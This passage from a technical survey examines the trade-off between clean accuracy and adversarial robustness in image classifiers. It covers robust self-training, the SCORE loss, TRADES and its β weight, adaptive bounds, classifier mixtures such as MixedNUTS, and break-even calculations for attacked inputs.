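2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
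3. Train a new model adversarially on both sets.

The standard model's labels on ordinary images keep the new model's predictions close to the standard model's where a change would reduce clean accuracy. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, the team proved that the new model's clean error is no higher than the standard model's and that its robust error is equally low. They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, using a 20-step gradient attack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

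| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| PGD adversarial training | None | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Robust self-training with PGD | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | None | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | 500,000 | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images improve both clean and robust accuracy, as the theory predicts. But they also help the standard model, so when both models are trained with them, the PGD-trained model's clean accuracy is still 4.6 points lower, compared with 7.9 points lower without them. The guarantee for linear regression evidently does not fully hold for this network.

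Robustness to some kinds of image change does not reduce clean accuracy. For rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about 10% of the image, training on the worst of ten random transformations raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### Changing the definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that the usual training objective creates part of the conflict. Some pictures are ambiguous, so they describe the truth by probabilities. Let $p_d(y|x)$ be the true probability of label $y$ for image $x$ and $p_\theta(y|x)$ the model's. The usual robust error compares the model's answer on the altered image $x'$ with the truth about the original:

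$$R_{\text{usual}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\right].$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. Suppose an image has a 90% probability of being a dog and a slightly blurrier neighbour has a 70% probability. A model that gives exactly these probabilities is right about both images, but this objective assigns it an error of 0.12 on the neighbour. Training therefore pushes the model towards giving the same probabilities throughout the neighbourhood, so its predictions vary less between similar images than the true probabilities do.

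Pang and colleagues' alternative, SCORE (self-consistent robust error), compares the model's answer on the altered image with the truth about that same image:

$$R_{\text{SCORE}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_d(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\right].$$

Under SCORE, a model that gives the true probabilities everywhere has zero error, so robustness and accuracy no longer conflict on this measure. In a one-dimensional test with 60,000 examples, training with SCORE nearly recovered the true probabilities, while training with the usual error converged to different ones.

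With real photographs nobody knows the true probabilities for the altered image, so SCORE is not directly usable. Pang and colleagues show that if a proper distance $\mathcal{D}$ replaces KL, the two errors stay close:

$$\left|R_{\text{usual}}^{\mathcal{D}} - C\right| \;\le\; R_{\text{SCORE}}^{\mathcal{D}} \;\le\; R_{\text{usual}}^{\mathcal{D}} + C .$$

Here $C$ is the largest change in the true probabilities within the bound, averaged over all images. Reducing the usual error helps at first, but pushing it below $C$ makes the model too smooth. The team suggests this contributes to robust overfitting.

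In practice, the method keeps the usual comparison with the original image and replaces KL divergence with the squared difference between the probabilities. With TRADES on a ResNet-18, this change and a cap on the loss raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.5% to 83.8%, and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.6%. A WideResNet-28-10 trained with generated data gained 2.6 points of clean accuracy and 0.3 points of robust accuracy over an earlier result. But that run also used a low weight for the TRADES penalty, and lowering this weight from 6 to 2 by itself raised clean accuracy from 86.6% to 89.3%.

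These gains suggest that the choice of loss causes some of the damage, but SCORE does not refute the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues. The theorem is about whether answers are right or wrong, not about probabilities. Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label never changes within the bound, and under that assumption their definition judges answers the same way as the usual one. The assumption fails in the invented task, where an unattacked example with reversed weak features almost always belongs to the other class. Under SCORE, the changed answer would therefore be correct, and the accurate classifier would count as robust even though an attacker could choose its output. That is reasonable only if people also see the other class in the altered picture. Pang and colleagues also concede that an empirical trade-off remains when data are limited.

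*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) relaxes the definition of robustness in another way, by letting a classifier fail on a small share of the perturbations within the bound. For some problems, this probabilistic robustness hardly reduces clean accuracy and needs no more examples than ordinary learning, however small the permitted share. But an attacker searches for the perturbations on which the classifier is allowed to fail. Standard networks already withstand most random perturbations, even at sizes where an attacker can find one that fools them, so the relaxed definition suits accidental changes better than deliberate ones.

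### Recent theory and the compatible explanations

Two theoretical papers from October 2026 seem to reach opposite conclusions. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* studies models that receive labelled examples as part of their input and then classify a new one. The classes form overlapping bell curves. Even with unlimited data, adversarial training with any perturbation bound above zero leaves clean error above the lowest possible, except in one special case.

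A two-feature task shows how such a permanent loss can arise. Let the class centres be ±1 in one feature and ±0.2 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. The most accurate classifier gives the features weights of 1 and 0.2 and is right 84.6% of the time. The best robust classifier against changes of up to 0.2 to each feature subtracts 0.2 from both weights, so it ignores the weaker feature and its clean accuracy is 84.1%. More training data cannot remove this half-point loss, though it is much smaller than the loss in the table for the task of Tsipras and colleagues.

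*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) gives a more optimistic result. For small ε, it limits how far the boundary between classes can move from that of the most accurate classifier to at most the order of √ε or ε, depending on the assumptions. The two results are compatible, because a loss can be permanent and still shrink to zero as ε does. The limit applies to the position of the boundary, not the share of images the classifier gets right. √ε also falls slowly and is still 0.18 at ε = 8/255, so little can be concluded about CIFAR-10 without the constants. The paper also discusses Nakkiran's proposal that adversarial training reduces accuracy when the available classifiers are too simple.

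Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest a reason why robustness might require a larger network. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. If a feature overlaps by 0.05 with each of 50 others, an attacker who raises all 50 by 0.1 shifts it by 0.25. Removing the overlap would protect the feature, but a network of the same size could then represent fewer features and might be less accurate.

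Gorton and Lewis found that, in small artificial networks, more superposition made attacks more damaging and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they could test only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, which they had to measure indirectly. They did not test whether reducing superposition causes the loss of clean accuracy.

| Explanation | Source of the loss in clean accuracy | With unlimited training data |
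|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | The attacker can reverse features that the best classifier needs | Remains |
| Raghunathan and colleagues | Too few examples to determine the function between and beyond them | Disappears |
| Pang and colleagues | The loss penalises correct probabilities on neighbouring images | Remains with the usual loss |
| Gorton and Lewis | The network has room for fewer features | Remains if the network does not grow |

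Most of these causes can act on the same network at once. Researchers disagree about whether any loss of clean accuracy would remain with unlimited data, a large enough network and a suitable loss function. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that it would, while Yang and colleagues and Raghunathan and colleagues think it would not. On CIFAR-10, limited data clearly accounts for much of the lost accuracy. When Wu and colleagues trained their robust transformer on generated images instead of the original ones, its clean accuracy and its accuracy under PGD each rose by about 17 points. A permanent conflict between robustness and clean accuracy cannot explain such a large gain in both, although it may explain some of the loss that remains.

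## How large the clean-accuracy cost is and what reduces it

The loss in clean accuracy depends on which standard model is the baseline. The top-ranked robust model for CIFAR-10 classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. That is almost six points below the best published standard result, 99.50%, but only about one point below the standard network that RobustBench lists for comparison, at 94.78%. A user who chooses the robust model over the best standard one gives up the full six points, but that gap reflects differences in network design and training data as well as the effect of adversarial training.

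### Which standard model to compare with

Bunzel calculated such gaps for all 186 robust models in the count, using several reference models. The best and median standard accuracies come from Papers with Code, a site that collects published results. For the architecture comparison, Bunzel looked up the accuracy of a standard network of the same design, or of a related design if nobody had published that figure. All gaps in the table are means, in percentage points of clean accuracy.

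| Dataset and bound | Best standard model | Gap to the best | Gap to the median | Gap to the same or a similar design | Gap to the same design only | Ten most robust models: gap to the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.50% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 99.50% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96.08% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 21.2 |
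| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 91.00% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 13.1 |

On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust models misclassify about 6.4% of clean images and the best standard model 0.5%. This is a gap of six points, but nearly 13 times as many errors. The gap has narrowed over time. On ImageNet, the robust models published in 2019 were on average 25 points less accurate than the best standard model of that year, and those published in 2024 were 14 points less accurate.

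The gap between robust models and the best standard model overstates how much adversarial training itself lowers clean accuracy. CoCa, which holds the ImageNet record of 91.0%, was pretrained on huge collections of captioned images, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no extra data. Bunzel tried to exclude standard models trained with extra data, but the best accuracy stayed the same for every dataset, so the labels used for this filter are probably unreliable.

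Comparing networks of the same design gives a better estimate, although 94 of the 184 matches are approximations and one of these seems to be wrong. Bunzel found no published standard accuracy for WideResNet-70-16 and used that of WideResNet-40-8, which is 95.34% on CIFAR-10. Bunzel apparently used the same number for CIFAR-100, because a robust model with 75.13% clean accuracy is listed there as 20.21 points below its reference. A standard WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the real gap for this model is probably closer to six points. The mean gap of 14.0 points for exact matches avoids this problem, but it comes from only ten models.

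Even when the robust and standard networks share an architecture, the accuracy cost is uncertain because training recipes differ. For a standard WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, Bunzel's reference accuracy is 96.0%, while RobustBench lists 94.78%. A robust WideResNet-28-10 with 92.44% clean accuracy therefore loses either 3.6 or 2.3 points, depending on the reference. That robust network also trained on 20 million generated images that the standard networks did not have. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that extra images help standard models too, so the loss would be larger if both had the same data.

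Some of Bunzel's figure captions contradict the tables. One caption says that no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.5%. The tables agree with the leaderboard, so they are more reliable. The leaderboard has no entries after 2024, so the count omits Wu and colleagues' transformer. Its clean accuracy of 95.76% is 3.7 points below that of the best standard model, a smaller gap than for any of the 98 models in the table's first row.

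### TRADES and its weight β

Generated data and larger networks improve both kinds of accuracy. Other methods let a developer choose how much of one to give up for the other. The best known is TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* introduced together with a way of splitting robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

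The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of images that the model gets wrong without an attack. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share that it gets right without an attack but that an attacker can push across a nearby class boundary. A model with 85% clean accuracy and 53% robust accuracy has a natural error of 15% and a boundary error of 32%.

TRADES gives each part its own term in the training loss. In its usual form, with $p_\theta(x)$ for the model's probabilities on image $x$, training minimises

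$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathrm{CE}\big(p_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)\right].$$

The first term of the TRADES loss is the cross-entropy on the clean image, which rewards correct answers. The second measures how far an attacker can move the model's probabilities within the bound. Suppose a blurry picture of a cat gets a 60% probability for "cat". Ordinary adversarial training pushes the network towards 100% on the attacked version, while the second term of TRADES pushes it only towards about 60%. Because this term does not use the correct label, developers can also compute it on unlabelled images.

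The inner attack is PGD with a random start, which is essential because the two sets of probabilities are identical at the original image, so the gradient of their divergence is zero there.

The weight β sets the balance between the terms. In an artificial example, a line is divided into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. With β near zero, the model learns every stripe and has no natural error, but an attacker can move any point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. With a very large β, the model gives the same answer everywhere, and both errors are 50%.

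On CIFAR-10, the inventors of TRADES trained a ResNet-18 with different weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at about 8/255.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Robust points gained per clean point lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | – |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% | 1.0 |
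| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.5 |

The first gains in robustness lower clean accuracy only a little, but the last ones lower it a lot. On MNIST, however, raising β from 0.1 to 5 improved accuracy under attack from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point. The researchers suggest that this is because digits are an easier task.

A common choice for CIFAR-10 is β = 6. With it, the much larger WideResNet-34-10 reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 88.6% and 49.1% at β = 1. AutoAttack later reduced the β = 6 network's robust accuracy to 53.1%, so the PGD figures in the table are probably a few points too high as well. Changing β means training a new network, which takes a lot of computation.

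### Smaller and image-specific bounds

A developer can also reduce the drop in clean accuracy by training against smaller perturbations. In the two-feature task from the previous section, robustness to changes of 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by about 0.5 points. Halving the bound to 0.1 reduces the drop to about 0.1 points, because the best robust classifier then keeps half of the weaker feature's weight instead of none of it.

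Bunzel's figures for CIFAR-10 fit this pattern. The ℓ2 bound of 0.5 keeps perturbations much shorter than the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 does, and the mean clean-accuracy gap to a similar design is 3.5 points instead of 7.6. The difference in norm may also explain part of the smaller gap. However, a smaller bound gives weaker protection against larger attacks.

A single bound also treats all images alike. For some CIFAR-10 images, a change within 8/255 is enough to make people see a different class, and training the network to keep the original label may distort the decision boundary for nearby clean images. Other images could tolerate a larger attack. In 2019, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman proposed instance-adaptive adversarial training, which gives each training image its own bound. The method raises an image's bound if the network withstands a slightly stronger attack on it and lowers the bound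 if the network fails at the current one. An attacker isn't limited to these individual bounds, so images with lowered bounds may remain vulnerable at 8/255.

Later methods adjust more than the bound. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, LAS-AT varies the strength of the training attack from image to image, and CFA varies its settings from class to class. RobustBench lists a WideResNet-34-10 trained with LAS-AT at 84.98% clean accuracy and 56.26% accuracy under AutoAttack. The TRADES network of the same design has the same clean accuracy but is three points less robust. But adversarial weight perturbation, a 2020 method that disturbs the network's weights during training and keeps one bound for all images, scores 85.36% on clean images and 56.17% under AutoAttack. These results do not clearly show that image-specific attacks reduce the clean-accuracy cost more than other training improvements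 do.

### Mixing a standard and a robust classifier

Instead of looking for one network that does both jobs, a developer can combine two finished networks. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*. The combined probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i(x) = (1-\alpha)\,p^{\text{std}}_i(x) + \alpha\,p^{\text{rob}}_i(x),$$

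where "std" is the standard network and "rob" the robust one. The weight α must be at least one half, since otherwise a fully confident standard network would always win the vote, even under attack.

Suppose α is 0.6 and an attack makes the standard network give 100% to "dog" for an image of a cat. If the robust network gives 85% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the mixture gives 51% to "cat" and 46% to "dog", so the attack fails. If the robust network gives only 70% to "cat" and 20% to "dog", the mixture gives 42% to "cat" and 52% to "dog", so the attack succeeds. In general, no attack can change the answer as long as the robust network's leading class stays ahead by at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is about 0.67 here.

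Now suppose nobody has attacked the picture, and the robust network wrongly gives "dog" 45% and "cat" 35%. If the standard network gives "cat" close to 100%, the mixture gives "cat" 61% and classifies the picture correctly.

The method works only if the robust network is more confident when it is right under attack than when it is wrong on clean images. For a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues found an average confidence margin of 0.77 for correct answers under attack and 0.43 for errors on clean images. The standard network was about as confident in its errors under attack (0.99) as in its correct answers on clean images (0.98), so its confidence doesn't indicate whether its answer is correct.

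Adaptive smoothing replaces the fixed α with one chosen for each image by a third network, which uses the internal activations of the other two to estimate which of them to rely on. An attacker can target this third network too, because making it output a small α lets the vulnerable standard network determine the prediction. An earlier detector of the same type had failed against attacks on both the detector and the classifier, so Bai and colleagues trained theirs on attacks that use its gradients and tested it with a version of AutoAttack that also tries to lower α. They claim robustness against the kinds of attack used in training, which is weaker than a guarantee.

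The mixing network can also learn to rely too heavily on the robust classifier, because that classifier is much more accurate on the training images than on new ones. The robust ResNet-18 correctly classified 93% of attacked training images but only 46% of attacked test images. Bai and colleagues added a second loss that directly trains the mixing network on which of the two classifiers to prefer.

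Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, went back to a fixed α and removed the need for training. MixedNUTS reduces the standard network's output to a plain vote for one class. It then changes the robust network's scores $z$ so that clear leads grow much more than narrow ones:

$$z' = s\cdot|u|^{p}\cdot\operatorname{sgn}(u), \qquad u = \text{Clamp}\big(\text{LN}(z)+c\big).$$

LN rescales each image's scores to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the clamp moves low scores towards zero. With $p = 3$ and $s = 0.5$, the gap between two classes with $u$ at 2 and 1 grows from 1 to 3.5, and the lead in probability grows from 0.46 to 0.94. For two classes at 1 and 0.8, the gap grows only from 0.2 to 0.24, and the lead from 0.10 to 0.12. When the two networks disagree, the robust network's prediction therefore prevails more reliably if its confidence is high, and the standard network's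 prediction prevails if that confidence is low.

A program tries 512 combinations of $s$, $p$ and $c$, and sets α so that the mixture should keep a chosen share of the robust network's correct answers under attack, usually 98.5%. The search takes seconds on a laptop, but it follows an attack on 1,000 images that takes one to three hours on a single GPU. A developer can later change the share by repeating only the search, whereas TRADES would require retraining.

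The first three rows of the table come from the RobustBench leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The last row shows Wu and colleagues' transformer, a single network, for comparison.

| Model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust network used in MixedNUTS | 93.27% | 71.07% | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% | 83.08% | 41.80% |
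| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% | 85.21% | 38.72% |
| ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 82.45% | 44.07% |

Adaptive smoothing has the smallest clean-accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's figures, at 4.27 points, although Bunzel attributes the smallest gap to MixedNUTS, which has a gap of 4.31. The difference is negligible, and MixedNUTS is 1.7 points more robust, so it is the better of the two on this dataset. The choice is less obvious on CIFAR-100, where adaptive smoothing is two points more accurate on clean images but three points less accurate under attack.

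Mixing a robust network with a standard one helps most on datasets where adversarial training lowers clean accuracy most. On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS gains nine points of clean accuracy for every point of robust accuracy it loses, but on CIFAR-10 it gains only 1.4 points for every point lost. On ImageNet, Bai and colleagues report that, compared with the robust network alone, MixedNUTS makes 12% fewer errors on clean images and 2.6% more under attack.

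Some of the gain comes from training the standard networks in these mixtures on extra images. The mixture also has to run two networks, although the second can be small enough to add only 25% to the computation. Most of the additional images that the mixture classifies correctly remain easy to attack. Among the CIFAR-100 images that MixedNUTS classifies correctly before an attack, attacks succeed on 50%, compared with 43% for the robust network alone.

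Reducing the standard network to a single vote also masks its gradient. Bai and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to get around the masking, and on CIFAR-10 their version lowered robust accuracy from 70.08% to 69.71%. The small difference suggests that masked gradients do not explain the result. The transformer in the last row still beats both mixtures on CIFAR-10 without a second network. On CIFAR-100, it is slightly less accurate than MixedNUTS on clean images, but its robust accuracy is two points higher.

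### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent work on small networks has mostly improved robustness while lowering clean accuracy. Gonçalves and colleagues compared several additions to an adversarially trained ResNet-18. EMFF estimates how uncertain the network's features are and uses that estimate to refine them, FTA2C aligns the features of clean and attacked images, and A3, the team's own module, rescales activations. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at 8/255.

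| Addition to the ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.04% | 44.28% |
| FPCM (2023) | 85.51% | 46.14% |
| RiFT (2023) | 85.57% | 46.21% |
| EMFF (2025) | 81.82% | 45.84% |
| FTA2C (2026) | 82.35% | 45.42% |
| A3 (2026) | 84.37% | 47.28% |

A3 has the highest robust accuracy and loses less than a point of clean accuracy. EMFF and FTA2C are worse than the older FPCM and RiFT on both measures. On CIFAR-100, A3, EMFF and FTA2C each reduce clean accuracy by two to three points, while FPCM and RiFT raise it by nearly one point. Bunzel reports 93.02% clean accuracy for a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at least seven points higher than any network in the table.

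*Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes the training attack instead. The new attack uses the direction that most changes the class probabilities as a whole, which is the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix. For a CIFAR-10 image this matrix is 3,072×3,072, but a 10×10 matrix with one row per class gives the same direction. The network trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Training uses a bound of 8/255, but the AutoAttack test uses an ℓ2 bound of 0.5, so the test scores are not comparable with those in the table or on the ℓ∞ leaderboard.

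### When robustness is worth its cost

Suppose a service can use a robust model with 94% clean and 75% robust accuracy, or a standard one with 99% and 0%. These are roughly the best figures for CIFAR-10. If an attacker has altered a share $q$ of the inputs, the two models are equally accurate when

$$94(1-q) + 75q = 99(1-q),$$

which gives $q = 5/80$, or about 6%. Above that share the robust model makes fewer errors, and below it the standard model does. In general, the break-even share is the clean accuracy lost, divided by the sum of the clean accuracy lost and the robust accuracy gained. The next table applies this rule to models from this section and from the leaderboards, assuming that the best standard models have no robust accuracy.

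| Less robust option | More robust option | Clean points lost | Robust points gained | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model, 99% and 0% | Robust model, 94% and 75% | 5.0 | 75.0 | 6% |
| Best standard ImageNet model | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 12.2 | 62.1 | 16% |
| Best standard CIFAR-100 model | WideResNet-70-16 | 20.9 | 42.7 | 33% |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-10 | Its robust network alone | 1.9 | 1.4 | 59% |
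| TRADES with β = 3, CIFAR-10 | TRADES with β = 5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 68% |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-100 | Its robust network alone | 7.9 | 0.9 | 90% |

Few services are likely to face attacks on more than half of their inputs, so by this measure MixedNUTS is nearly always better than its robust network alone, and raising β from 3 to 5 is rarely worthwhile.

The calculation counts all errors equally, which may be wrong. If an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much damage as an ordinary one, the break-even share in the first row falls from 6% to 0.7% of inputs. The calculation also assumes that attackers have the model's weights and stay within the training bound. If they don't have the weights, the standard model will withstand some attacks, and the break-even share rises.

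The share of inputs that must be attacked before adversarial training makes up for its loss of clean accuracy is much higher when attackers don't keep to the bound used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained ImageNet-100 model has higher overall accuracy than a normally trained model once 12% of inputs are under ℓ∞ attack at 4/255. If the attacks warp the images slightly instead, more than 60% of inputs would have to be attacked.
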